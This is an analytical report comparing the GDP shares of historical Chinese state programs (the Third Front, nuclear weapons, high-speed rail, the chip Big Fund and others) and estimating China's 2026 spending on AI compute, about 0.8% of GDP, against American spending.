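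The result is very different for AI chips. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-center AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. If the other suppliers were mostly Chinese, domestic companies came close to the 70% target in this one market, a year late. But IDC counted units, and a Chinese accelerator is usually less powerful than an Nvidia one.

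### SMIC, YMTC and CXMT

The fund has had its best results with a few large manufacturers. It put 60–70% of its phase-one money into manufacturing and only about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce (2025).

The Big Fund's second phase made its largest single investment, $1.5 billion, in SMIC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). CSIS estimated that by mid-2025 SMIC had about 6% of world production, third behind TSMC and Samsung, and was two to three generations behind TSMC in technology. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit more than doubled. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* quotes a Beijing analyst who thinks the gap with the leading foreign firms is "no longer wide".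 Sales growth is weak evidence for that, because customers who can't buy from TSMC will buy from SMIC however wide the gap is.

YMTC, in Wuhan, makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers. Phases one and two of the Big Fund own 11.97% and 11.38% of it. By September 2025 YMTC could start a third expansion, worth $2.9 billion, with money from Hubei province and apparently none from the Big Fund.

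CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers. Hefei's government took on most of the early risk by financing about 80% of the company's first project in 2016. Phase two of the national fund later took a direct stake of around 8.73%. CXMT lost 21.1 billion yuan over 2023–2025 while investing about twice its revenue. By 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker.

Then memory prices soared. Global Times' *China's CXMT to invest 18b yuan in DRAM R&D and testing capacity* reports that CXMT raised 57.92 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026, in Asia's largest share listing of the year up to then. It sold 118.7 billion yuan of memory in the third quarter, seven times as much as a year earlier and more than in the previous three years combined. The company credits new capacity, better yields and higher prices during a shortage that began in 2025. Higher prices must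 explain most of the increase, because no chipmaker can expand its capacity sevenfold in a year. But CXMT could take advantage of the shortage only because it had kept building through years of losses.

### Failures and corruption

Wuhan Hongxin, also known as HSMC, is the best-known failure. In 2017 its founders announced a 128 billion yuan advanced chip factory, nearly as much as the Big Fund's entire first phase. They recruited a former TSMC research chief to run it. The company ran out of money, a district government took it over in 2020, and it dismissed its staff in early 2021 without starting production. Local officials had backed the project, and the losses fell mainly on local funders and unpaid contractors.

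Tsinghua Unigroup, 51% owned by Tsinghua University, was a larger financial failure. It was the biggest recipient of government support in the OECD's sample, and had bought the chip designers Spreadtrum and RDA with the Big Fund's help. It borrowed heavily to expand, defaulted on its bonds in late 2020 and went into court-supervised restructuring the next year. Creditors lost money, but its operating businesses mostly survived, including YMTC, which Unigroup had helped to found. The collapse was therefore less wasteful than it looks, because the factories kept running and the engineers kept working.

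Investigators turned to the Big Fund itself in 2022. The scandals that followed brought down several executives, including former president Lu Jun and former general manager Ding Wenwu, both still awaiting trial in 2026, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. The fund was especially exposed to this kind of abuse because a few managers decided which private companies would get billions of yuan, and investments that take ten years to pay off give no early sign of a bad choice.

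### Where the money has gone since 2024

Phase one is now selling some of its shares. In early 2026 it announced plans to cut its 5.73% stake in the chip designer Anlogic by up to two percentage points and its 15.49% stake in a Shanghai wafer maker by up to three. Phase one is eleven years old, and a fund of that age normally sells its shares and returns the money to its investors. Phase three still has most of its 344 billion yuan to spend. China Policy, relaying the business magazine Caixin, therefore goes too far in reading these sales as the end of a decade of subsidies.

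The Big Fund has increased its holding in SMIC. In June 2026 SMIC issued new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to buy the 49% of a Beijing subsidiary that it did not already own. Cao (2026) reported that the fund was one of the sellers and became SMIC's third-largest shareholder through the exchange. Because SMIC paid in shares, the deal transferred ownership without adding to spending on chips.

Phase three seemed at first to be moving away from funding factories. In August 2026 the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, relayed by TrendForce, described three areas of investment: advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit; equipment and materials; and AI chips. The fund's flagship equipment deal was 450 million yuan for Tuojing Jianke, which makes machines for bonding the layers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor. Tuojing Jianke had revenue of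 just 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025, so the investment was a long-term bet. Phase three has also backed a 60 billion yuan national AI fund, set up in January 2025, which TrendForce reports has invested in a developer of computing chips.

This shift made sense because phase one neglected equipment, which the United States and its allies then restricted. But it was slow, and by August the vehicle responsible for packaging had disclosed only two investments, one of them for 300 million yuan. The corruption cases probably made managers cautious, as investors quoted by Caixin had expected.

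The same packaging vehicle soon agreed to put $625.5 million (about 4.2 billion yuan) into Hua Hong's Wuxi factory, nine times the size of the Tuojing Jianke deal. The factory will use well-established technology to make specialty chips, such as those that manage power, which is the kind of project ijiwei thought phase three had given up. By October the new shareholders were on the company register, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). DIGITIMES reported on 5 November that phase three was turning to large-scale manufacturing and equipment acquisitions.

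It is too early to say which account will hold over the fund's 15 years. The government's 2026–2030 plan for electronics manufacturing doesn't settle the question, because almost any chip investment would fit its top priority. People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) describes that priority as "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits".

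### Funds or export controls?

China's chipmakers grew fastest after the United States tightened its export controls, so some people argue that the controls helped them more than the Big Fund did. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to buy worse ones at home. When it can't buy them, it turns to domestic suppliers, which gain customers, revenue and experience that state shareholdings don't provide.

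The AI chip market fits this argument well. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000. SMIC now earns 90.8% of its revenue in China. But Beijing also restricts Chinese buyers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accuses it of forcing manufacturers to design domestic chips into their products, under policies dating back to 2015. Beijing may therefore have caused some of Nvidia's lost sales, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many.

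In memory chips, by contrast, captive demand mattered less than state money and a worldwide shortage. YMTC and CXMT were both founded in 2016, before the main export controls, when Chinese phone and computer makers could buy all the memory they wanted from Samsung. Private investors would hardly have funded a decade of losses against such competitors, so the factories exist because of state money. CXMT is suddenly rich because of the shortage.

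The controls also hurt SMIC directly by keeping the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of its factories. This is a large part of why SMIC trails TSMC. It can grow very quickly on subsidies and captive customers without catching up. CSIS's China program calls the result a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge, which was a fair description on the evidence up to 2025.

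OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026) attributes 60% of expanding Chinese firms' gains in world market share to subsidies, against 22% for expanding firms worldwide. The estimate covers many industries and two decades, so it doesn't measure how much the Big Fund contributed to China's progress in chips. *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, from IGCC, a University of California institute, gives more weight to competition between local governments. That competition led to both Hefei's successful bet on CXMT and Wuhan's failed bet on Hongxin.

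The two causes are also hard to separate because American export controls may have led Beijing to put in more money, as Fortune's report on phase three suggested. Most plausibly, state funds, especially local ones, paid for factories that the market would not have built, and the controls then brought in the orders to fill those making AI processors. Without the earlier spending, Chinese buyers cut off from Nvidia would have had far fewer domestic chips to buy.

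## How do the four programs compare, and are they a fair sample?

The Third Front's share of China's economy was more than 80 times the Big Fund's share so far. The weapons program and the railways fall in between. The table includes only the nuclear work in the weapons program's cost, because there is no usable estimate for the missiles or the satellite.

| | Third Front | Nuclear program | Railways | Big Fund |
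|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1964–1980 | 1955–1970 | 2008–2025 | Since 2014 |
| What the cost covers | All capital construction in the region | Nuclear work, mostly to 1964 | All railway investment | Money the fund has raised |
| Total cost | 205 billion yuan | 2.5–10.7 billion yuan | 13 trillion yuan | 687 billion yuan |
| Average share of GDP | 4.6% | 0.2–0.9% | 0.9% | 0.055% |
| Peak share of GDP | 6–7% | about 0.8% | 2.0% | Unknown |
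| Years to reach the peak | 6 | 9 | 1 | Unknown |
| Main scarce input | Skilled workers and machinery | Trained scientists | Routes with enough passengers | Advanced chipmaking machines |
| Result | New inland industry, about half of it not worth continuing | Atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, satellite in 1970 | 50,400 km of high-speed line and about 6 trillion yuan of debt | A few strong chipmakers, but far short of both supply targets |

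The programs' cost totals cover different sources of money. The railway total includes investment from every source, while the Big Fund's total includes only one state investor's money. All state support for chips comes to about 0.1 to 0.15% of GDP a year. Tom's Hardware reports a total of about $142 billion for 2014–2023, citing a chart by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade body. That is 0.10% of GDP. Adding the chip companies' own investment would raise the share considerably, but it would still be less than 1%.

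The peaks also need to be interpreted with care. The nuclear program's peak year, 1964, is the last year in Barnett's estimate, so spending may have kept rising afterward. His peak figure is lower than the top of the range for average spending because the two figures come from different estimates. Railway investment peaked one year after the first high-speed line opened, but this was five years after the first network plan, so planners had plenty of lines ready to build.

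The Third Front's 4.6% of GDP and the nuclear program's 0.9% can't be added to get a combined 5.5%. The nuclear estimates mostly stop in 1964, just as the Third Front begins, and the Third Front total already includes the nuclear plants built inland after that.

### The same shares in today's money

China's GDP in 2025 was 140.2 trillion yuan. Multiplying a program's past share of GDP by that figure gives its present equivalent in yuan, which we convert to dollars at the June 2026 exchange rate of 6.77 yuan to the dollar. For the Third Front, 4.6% of 140.2 trillion is 6.45 trillion yuan, or $953 billion, a year.

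| Program | Share of GDP | Yuan a year | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, average | 0.055% | 0.077 trillion | $11 billion |
| Nuclear program, low estimate | 0.2% | 0.28 trillion | $41 billion |
| Railways in 2025 | 0.64% | 0.90 trillion | $133 billion |
| Nuclear program, high estimate | 0.9% | 1.26 trillion | $186 billion |
| Railways at their peak | 2% | 2.80 trillion | $414 billion |
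| Third Front, average | 4.6% | 6.45 trillion | $953 billion |

The dollar figures are approximate because they depend on the exchange rate. Xinhua's *China's GDP grows 5 pct in 2025, hitting annual target* (2026) put GDP at $20.01 trillion in January, but at the June rate it is $20.7 trillion. At the average rate for 2025, the Third Front's share of GDP comes to $903 billion. That is $50 billion less than at the June rate, a difference more than four times the Big Fund's yearly average.

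The past figures also show how fast spending can rise. Railway investment rose from 1.3% of GDP to 2.0% in a single year, and construction in the Third Front provinces rose from 4.5% to 5.6%. At today's GDP, those increases would be about $145 billion and $228 billion. Both programs spent mostly on things China could supply itself, such as steel, cement and labor.

### Which program does AI resemble?

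Of the four programs, the Big Fund is technologically closest to AI compute, because both depend on advanced chips. The atomic bomb program, the more popular comparison, never required China to mass-produce a product while rivals kept improving theirs. It is a better guide to what happens when a country assigns most of its best specialists to one task.

Railways are the obvious model for data center construction, because contractors built thousands of kilometers to the same few designs and a data center company can repeat a building in much the same way. However, the comparison applies to at most about a fifth of the cost of AI compute, since hardware makes up about 80%.

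Fear of attack drove both Mao-era programs, the Third Front and the nuclear program. The link is clearer for the Third Front, since Mao's colleagues backed it fully only after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. Export controls also put China under foreign pressure, but losing a supplier is much less frightening than the prospect of bombing. Fear also doesn't determine a program's size, since the nuclear program took a small fraction of the Third Front's share.

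None of the four programs relied mainly on private firms to do the building. The Big Fund comes closest, since it invests in companies that also raise money elsewhere, but several of the largest of these companies are partly state-owned. AI compute in China depends much more on private technology companies, which expect to earn a return.

The estimate therefore depends largely on which program AI is thought to resemble. Someone who compares AI to the chip industry might start from $11 billion a year, or $20–30 billion with all state support included. Someone who compares it to a railway starts from $133–414 billion, and someone who expects China to respond as if to a mortal threat can point to $953 billion. All three can cite a historical precedent, which is a good reason to distrust an argument that uses only one.

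### Did the larger programs do better?

The Third Front was the largest program by share of GDP, followed by the railways, the nuclear program and the Big Fund. Ranking their results takes some judgment, but a reasonable order from best to worst is the nuclear program, the railways, the Big Fund and the Third Front. By this ranking, the largest program did worst, but the railways came second in both size and results.

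Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation takes the difference between each program's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. Here the differences are 3, 0, 2 and 1, so the squares add up to 14, and for four cases:

1 − (6 × 14) ÷ (4 × 15) = −0.4

So a larger share went with a somewhat worse result. But four results can fall in 24 different orders, and nine of those give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so chance alone would produce one that low 37.5% of the time. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance in two of the 24 orders, or 8% of the time, so no ranking of four cases could meet the usual statistical standard of 5%.

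Removing the Third Front also changes the sign of the correlation, which is +0.5 among the other three programs. If the missiles and the satellite cost as much as the nuclear work, the weapons program probably took a larger share than the railways, which would raise that correlation to +1.

More cases would not fully solve the problem, because a program's share mostly reflects the size of its task. Rebuilding a country's heavy industry in the mountains costs more than building a bomb, even if it is managed well. A successful program can also attract more money, as probably happened with the railways, whose planners kept raising their targets.

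Comparing periods within one program avoids some of this. The share of Third Front investment that became usable plant was lowest in 1966–1970, when the program was expanding fastest. China has fewer promising routes for its later high-speed rail lines than it had for the early ones. Both cases suggest that each extra yuan buys less when a program grows very fast or very large, which seems more useful for thinking about AI than ranking the four programs.

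### Programs missing from the list

Famous programs can be a misleading sample if success helped make them famous. For example, if a government starts 100 programs and 30 succeed, historians might write about 24 of the successes but only 14 of the failures. A reader who studies all 38 would find a success rate of 63%, about twice the true rate of 30%.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that this kind of selection happens with Chinese industrial policy. It says failures greatly outnumber successes in aircraft and semiconductors. Cato opposes industrial policy in general, and the number of failures is a poor measure of financial results, since one successful chipmaker can be worth more than a dozen bankrupt ones. Still, its point about selection is sound, and most failures are smaller and less memorable than Wuhan Hongxin.

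Selection bias matters less when the question is how much China could spend, because an upper limit should be based on the largest programs, whether or not they succeeded. The most serious omission is therefore the Great Leap Forward, which was larger than any of the four.

Mao launched the Great Leap in 1958 to overtake Britain's industrial output within fifteen years. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that the government raised accumulation, the planners' measure of investment, from 24.9% of national income in 1957 to 43.8% in 1959. Most of this investment went into heavy industry. In 1958 alone, the government brought 16.4 million rural workers to the cities, about twice the industrial workforce of 1957.

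National income in those accounts is narrower than GDP. Fixed investment rose from 17% of GDP in 1957 to 32% in 1960, based on investment data from Cheremukhin and colleagues and the current GDP series. From 1958 to 1960 it averaged 12 percentage points above its 1957 level, equal to about $2.5 trillion a year at today's GDP. The increase is more than twice the Third Front's share, even though it counts only additional investment and the Third Front figure counts all spending in the region.

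The investment drive soon collapsed. Real GDP fell by 27% in 1961, and fixed investment had fallen to 15% of GDP by 1962. Output in industry and construction that year was only 5% above its 1957 level. Grain output had fallen by 15% in 1959 and by another 16% in 1960. Estimates of the deaths that followed range from 18.5 million to 30 million.

An and colleagues used provincial data to estimate what caused the fall in grain output. They attribute 52% of the fall to the state taking so much grain that peasants were too malnourished to work properly, 29% to the diversion of labor and other resources to industry, and 17.5% to communal dining, which wasted food. They attribute another 16% to bad weather, the main official explanation, and estimate that fertilizer and other modern inputs offset about the same amount.

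The high investment rate can't have caused the famine by itself. China invested nearly half its GDP in 2012, a larger share than in 1959, without a famine, according to data from Cheremukhin and colleagues. By then it was rich enough to invest that much and still feed itself. In 1958 the food and labor for the investment drive came from farms that could barely support the people on them. Local officials had reported enormous harvests, and planners believed that collective farming had made agriculture far more productive.

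The Great Leap Forward shows that the state could force investment far above what the economy could bear, at least for two or three years. It would be wrong to count that excess as spare capacity. An AI program of 1 or 2% of GDP would not cause a famine, but it could repeat the planners' mistake of spending money in expectation of productivity gains that never arrive.

The Three Gorges Dam is famous, but its cost was small relative to China's GDP. Shine's *Three Gorges Dam goes way over budget*, a Shanghai news report, puts the cost at 254.2 billion yuan, including 69.3 billion for rehousing people from flooded towns and villages. Construction ran from December 1994 to December 2009, according to CGTN's *Three Gorges Project gets 'completion acceptance'* (2020). GDP over 1994–2009 totaled about 238 trillion yuan in Cheremukhin and colleagues' data, so the world's largest hydropower project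 took only 0.11% of GDP, about the same share as state support for chips.

The dam cost 4.5 times the 57 billion yuan that officials estimated when the legislature approved it in 1992. Inflation explains part of the increase. Prices across the economy rose by about 70% from 1992 to 2000, which would have brought the estimate to 97 billion yuan. If the two figures cover the same work, the dam still cost about 2.6 times the estimate in 2000 prices. The multiple would be somewhat lower if the estimate were adjusted to the higher prices of the last years of construction.

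The finished dam works as intended. It has 22.5 gigawatts of capacity and produced 98.1 billion kilowatt-hours in one year, according to Shine's *US$45.5m of Three Gorges relocation fund misused*. That is an average of 11.2 gigawatts, more than the 7.4 gigawatts of capacity that Epoch AI estimates for an American AI project. The same report describes an audit which found that mismanagement had added 808 million yuan to the cost. This was only 0.3% of the total, so it explains very little of the overrun.

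For readers interested in private builders, electric vehicles are the best program to add to the sample. CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) estimated that government support for the industry totaled about $231 billion over 2009–2023, including $45.2 billion in 2023, according to Carscoops, a car news site. Support averaged roughly 0.13% of GDP a year and reached 0.25% in 2023. The 2023 share would be about $52 billion at today's GDP.

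China made 16.5 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in 2025, 48% of its motor vehicle output, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. Subsidies were only part of the reason, because the government also required carmakers to electrify part of their output and made license plates easier to get for electric cars. Such rules cost the state little, so spending as a share of GDP understates how hard the government pushed. Cato cites the industry's overcapacity and financial strain as reasons to doubt even this success. Those are real costs, but the industry has clearly done more than survive on subsidies, since it makes nearly half the country's vehicles.

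Adding these three cases raises the top of the range but barely changes the median, which for the seven is the nuclear program, at 0.2 to 0.9% of GDP. If the seven were independent draws from the same population, a new program would fall outside their range 25% of the time, compared with 40% for the original four. But the added cases, like the original four, are on the list because people remember them, so the seven are not a random sample either.

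The programs' dates matter more than their median. Both programs that took over 2% of GDP date from the planned economy, when the state could hold down consumption and order workers into jobs. Of the programs since 1978, only the railways have exceeded 0.25%, and they peaked at 2%. (The 2008 stimulus was larger, but it paid for many things, including railways.) A forecast that China will spend 4 or 5% of GDP on AI compute therefore has to rely on evidence from the planned economy, which no longer exists.

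### China's total spending on industrial policy

Estimates of all state support for favored industries seem to offer a modern precedent for a much larger share of GDP. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund staff paper (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), puts the cost of that support at about 4% of GDP a year, not far below the Third Front's share. Today, 4% of GDP would be $828 billion.

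Their estimate covers cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for both private and state-owned firms. They used listed companies' financial reports and the land registry, and converted all the support into an equivalent cost to the government budget. They also estimate that the policies lowered productivity by about 1.2%, because some firms received too much labor and capital and others too little. Subsidies led to too much production, while trade barriers and regulation held production down.

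CSIS's estimate for 2019, at least 1.73% of GDP, is less than half as large. It covers nine kinds of support, including state investment funds. The largest is cheap credit to state-owned firms, at 0.52% of GDP. These firms paid 1.4 percentage points less interest than private firms on bonds and 0.5 points less on bank loans, and CSIS multiplied those differences by the state firms' debts. The credit figure leaves out cheap credit to private firms, and the subsidy figures leave out unlisted private companies because the data don't exist.

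These omissions make the CSIS figure a minimum. Scott Kennedy, one of the researchers, later changed some assumptions and found that the total could be about 4.9% of GDP, according to The Wire China. So the true figure could well be near 4%, but estimates range from 1.7% to 4.9% depending on what they include.

None of this is a precedent for spending 4% of GDP on a single industry. Support for chips has taken about 0.1 to 0.15% of GDP a year, and support for electric vehicles took about 0.25% at its height. Both were among the government's highest priorities, yet chips received only about 3% of the IMF paper's total for support, and electric vehicles about 6%. The Big Fund is also a small part of the money in state investment funds. The research firm Zero2IPO, whose figures CSIS cites, counted 1,851 such funds by the end of 2020, which had raised 5.65 trillion yuan (about half of what they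 had announced). The Big Fund's first two phases came to 6% of the amount raised.

To give AI the whole 4%, Beijing would have to take support away from every other industry. Much of that support isn't cash that a ministry could move. A tax break for a battery maker becomes money for AI only if the government cancels it and collects the tax. Garcia-Macia and colleagues find that tax breaks are a growing part of the total. Cheap land is also hard to redirect, since a site in a small inland city may be useless to a data center company.

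Local governments would also resist cuts to industrial support. Cities often copy each other's choice of industries, and firms in the cities that copy end up with lower revenue, profits and productivity, according to research summarized in Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. Cutting support for those firms might do very little economic harm to the country, but each city would lose factories and jobs it had paid to attract.

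The estimates also differ from the four programs' costs because they include only what a cheap loan saves the borrower, while the railway figures include everything the loan pays for. A small amount of support can therefore accompany a very large investment, so support equal to 4% of GDP is not a similar burden to construction equal to 4.6% of GDP.

Support may also be getting harder to concentrate. In *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) argue that Beijing now intervenes at every stage of production, from basic inputs to services and frontier technologies. The US Chamber of Commerce published the study, and it has an interest in making the policy look formidable because it lobbies for American companies that compete with Chinese ones. If the study is right, AI has to share government support with more industries than chips did in 2014.

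## How much is China already spending on AI compute?

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. Under the plan, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers, and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. The government would pay mainly with state investment funds and sovereign debt, including ultra-long special treasury bonds, which run for more than ten years. Banks and private investors would also contribute.

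The people who described the plan spoke anonymously and said it was at an early stage and could change. Avcioglu (2026) noted that neither the planning commission nor the finance ministry had announced such a program. But the Chinese press was reporting a similar number. 鉅亨網's *25兆元人民幣規模 中國啟動「六張網」超級基建*, a Taiwanese summary of mainland reports from about the same time, put the computing network at more than 400 billion yuan in 2026 and more than 2 trillion over five years.

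Spread evenly over five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year, or 0.29% of China's 2025 GDP. The average share would be 0.25% if GDP keeps growing by 4% a year at current prices, as it did in 2025. Bloomberg's sources also said that including the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan, or 0.71% of 2025 GDP a year. That larger figure is a poor measure of AI spending. The planning commission separately expects more than 5 trillion yuan of grid investment in 2026–2030 to meet electricity demand and absorb wind and solar power, and most of that would presumably happen without any new data centers.

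### What the government has confirmed

The computing network has official status as one of "six networks", along with water, power, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for planning and building all six on 28 April 2026 and discussed them again on 30 July, according to China Media Group. On 31 July, Jiang Yi, a spokesperson for the planning commission, put new direct investment in the computing network at 4 trillion yuan for 2026–2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That averages 0.57% of 2025 GDP a year, twice the share in Bloomberg's draft.

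The 4 trillion yuan figure is a forecast, not a budget. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) reports that Jiang attributed it to unnamed institutions. Jiang also said that companies would make most of the investment. State-owned China Mobile counts as a company, so his claim is compatible with Bloomberg's account of who would run the data centers, but it is hard to reconcile with sovereign debt paying for most of the network.

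The state's contribution may be small. 鉅亨網 reports that special treasury bonds, local bonds and policy finance provide 1.3 trillion yuan for all six networks. Officials expected more than 7 trillion yuan of investment in the networks and other key fields in 2026, according to CNS's *「6つのネットワーク」整備が高品質な発展を支える*. Computing's 400 billion yuan is about 6% of that. If computing received the same share of the state financing, it would get about 75 billion yuan, or 0.05% of GDP.

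In October the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines calling for an integrated national computing network. On 26 November three agencies published a plan for the communications network up to 2030, including faster links between computing hubs (Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*). The plan also aims for computing clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026). As of the end of November, the government does not appear to have confirmed Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan figure or how it would be funded.

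### What the companies spend

Chinese technology companies already spend more in a year than the draft plan would. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed firms to invest 932 billion yuan in AI infrastructure in 2026, up 103% from 2025, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). That implies they invested about 459 billion yuan in 2025. Their investment would rise from 0.33% to 0.64% of GDP if GDP grows by 4% in 2026. Rhodium forecasts more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2027.

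These forecasts make the official five-year figure of 4 trillion yuan look low. Thirteen companies would invest more than 2.1 trillion yuan in the first two years, leaving less than 1.9 trillion for their investment in the other three years and everyone else's in all five. Either the planning commission's institutions count a narrower range of spending, or they expect investment to slow.

Two other estimates are lower because they cover fewer companies. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts the combined capital expenditure of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at about $35 billion in 2024, more than $50 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. Bloomberg estimates nearly $66 billion for the leading internet companies in 2026, up 77%, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 陸企主要投向硬體*.

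ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably explains most of the gap between those two figures. It is not publicly listed and publishes no regular accounts, so analysts who work from company filings tend to leave it out. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu do publish figures. Together they spent 126 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, nearly twice as much as in the first, according to estimates by the investment bank Jefferies in JRJ's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). In the third quarter Tencent spent 81.4 billion, more than in the whole of 2025, and Alibaba 50.5 billion (City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the three companies will have spent about 455 billion yuan in 2026, or $67 billion, almost exactly Bloomberg's figure. Subtracting that from SemiAnalysis's $100 billion leaves roughly 220 billion yuan for ByteDance.

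This figure is the difference between two rough estimates, so it could easily be off by a quarter. ByteDance has been spending more than it planned, but Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, cites rising memory costs as well as demand for AI. Higher memory prices raise spending without adding computation.

In early 2025, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, it would spend that much in under two years. An Alibaba Cloud executive now expects the company to spend far more over the next five years, according to HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026).

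### Counting each yuan once

As with support for chips, adding the state plan to the company totals would count some money twice. If a city pays 20 million yuan towards a company's 100 million yuan data center, the city reports 20 million of support and the company may report 100 million of spending. Those figures add up to 120 million, although the total investment is only 100 million.

ByteDance leases almost all of its data centers, so it pays for the servers while its landlords pay for the buildings. A spending total should include the landlords' investment along with ByteDance's, but not ByteDance's rent, because that would count the buildings twice. SemiAnalysis's total for the four companies leaves out the landlords' investment.

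The table converts dollar estimates at 6.77 yuan and divides by a 2026 GDP of 145.8 trillion yuan, which assumes 4% growth.

| What the estimate covers | 2026 spending (billion yuan) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Leading internet companies (Bloomberg) | 447 | 0.31% |
| ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (SemiAnalysis) | 677 | 0.46% |
| 13 listed firms (Rhodium) | 932 | 0.64% |
| The 13 firms and ByteDance | about 1,150 | 0.79% |
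| The 13 firms, ByteDance and a 400 billion yuan state network | about 1,550 | 1.06% |

The last row is probably too high. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu account for about 455 billion of Rhodium's 932 billion, the other ten firms spend about 477 billion. Those ten probably include the big state telecom companies, which are listed and would run most of the national network. If so, the last row counts much of their spending twice.

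State AI funds hardly change the result. The 60 billion yuan national AI fund would add only 0.04% of GDP even if it were all spent in one year. Local computing subsidies could add more, but nobody seems to have published a reliable national total, and much of that money goes to companies whose spending is already counted in the table.

China is therefore spending between 0.5 and 1.1% of GDP on AI compute in 2026, and 0.8% is a reasonable central estimate. The true figure could be lower because some of the money goes abroad, where Alibaba is opening data centers in France, Finland, Malaysia and other countries. Tencent's third-quarter spending also included large advance payments for computing power, part of which it may not receive until later. The figure could be higher because the company totals count only investment, which leaves out what Chinese firms pay to rent computing power in other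 countries' data centers.

Even 0.8% is a high share compared with the earlier programs. It is more than China now invests in its railways, and companies reached it with little direct state funding.

### The American comparison

Bloomberg compared the Chinese draft with the $725 billion that American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Inc. Russia lists those companies as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The draft's 400 billion yuan a year is about $59 billion, or 8% of the American figure.

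The gap is smaller when company spending is included. Rhodium puts China's AI buildout at 15 to 20% of the American level. The gap narrows further as a share of GDP, since China's 0.8% is about a third of the roughly 2.4% of American GDP that the four companies' $725 billion represents (using the GDP that Berg and Ho's percentages imply). To match the four companies dollar for dollar, China would have to spend about 4.9 trillion yuan, or 3.4% of its GDP.

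The comparison is rough. The $725 billion probably includes some warehouses, offices, and foreign data centers, and it leaves out every other American company that buys AI chips.

Chinese companies do not obviously invest less of their revenue than American ones. In the third quarter, Tencent and Google each put about 40% of their revenue into capital expenditure, and both spent more cash than they took in. Jefferies found a wider gap in the second quarter, when the three Chinese companies spent 25% of revenue and their American counterparts spent 33%. Over four quarters, the Chinese firms' capital expenditure had grown by only 30%, against 76% for the Americans, so the Chinese surge is recent. American companies spend more in dollars mostly because they are larger. Tencent's quarterly revenue is around $31 billion, and comparable American firms bring in several times that.

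Data centers are cheaper to build in China because labor, components and construction cost less and local governments offer incentives. But hardware makes up about 80% of the total cost, so halving the cost of everything else would save only 10%. Using Chinese chips more than cancels that saving. Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026 that a given amount of computation takes two to four times as much capital on Chinese chips as on imported ones.

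China looks much closer to the United States when measured by electrical capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, against 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. That is 43% of the American total, more than twice China's share in Rhodium's estimate, probably because the 24 gigawatts include many older data centers built for websites and storage, whose equipment costs much less per gigawatt. These counts are also very uncertain. Published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, which is why SemiAnalysis examined more than 1,000 facilities one by one.

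### How the leadership describes the effort

In public statements, Chinese leaders apply the whole-nation system to AI. This system concentrates state, military, academic and company resources on one goal. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session on AI that China should make full use of a "new" version of it, and in the same passage he called for self-reliance and a focus on applications. The party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan, adopted that October, apply the term to a list of technologies that includes integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. AI appears mainly in a separate passage about using it throughout the economy.

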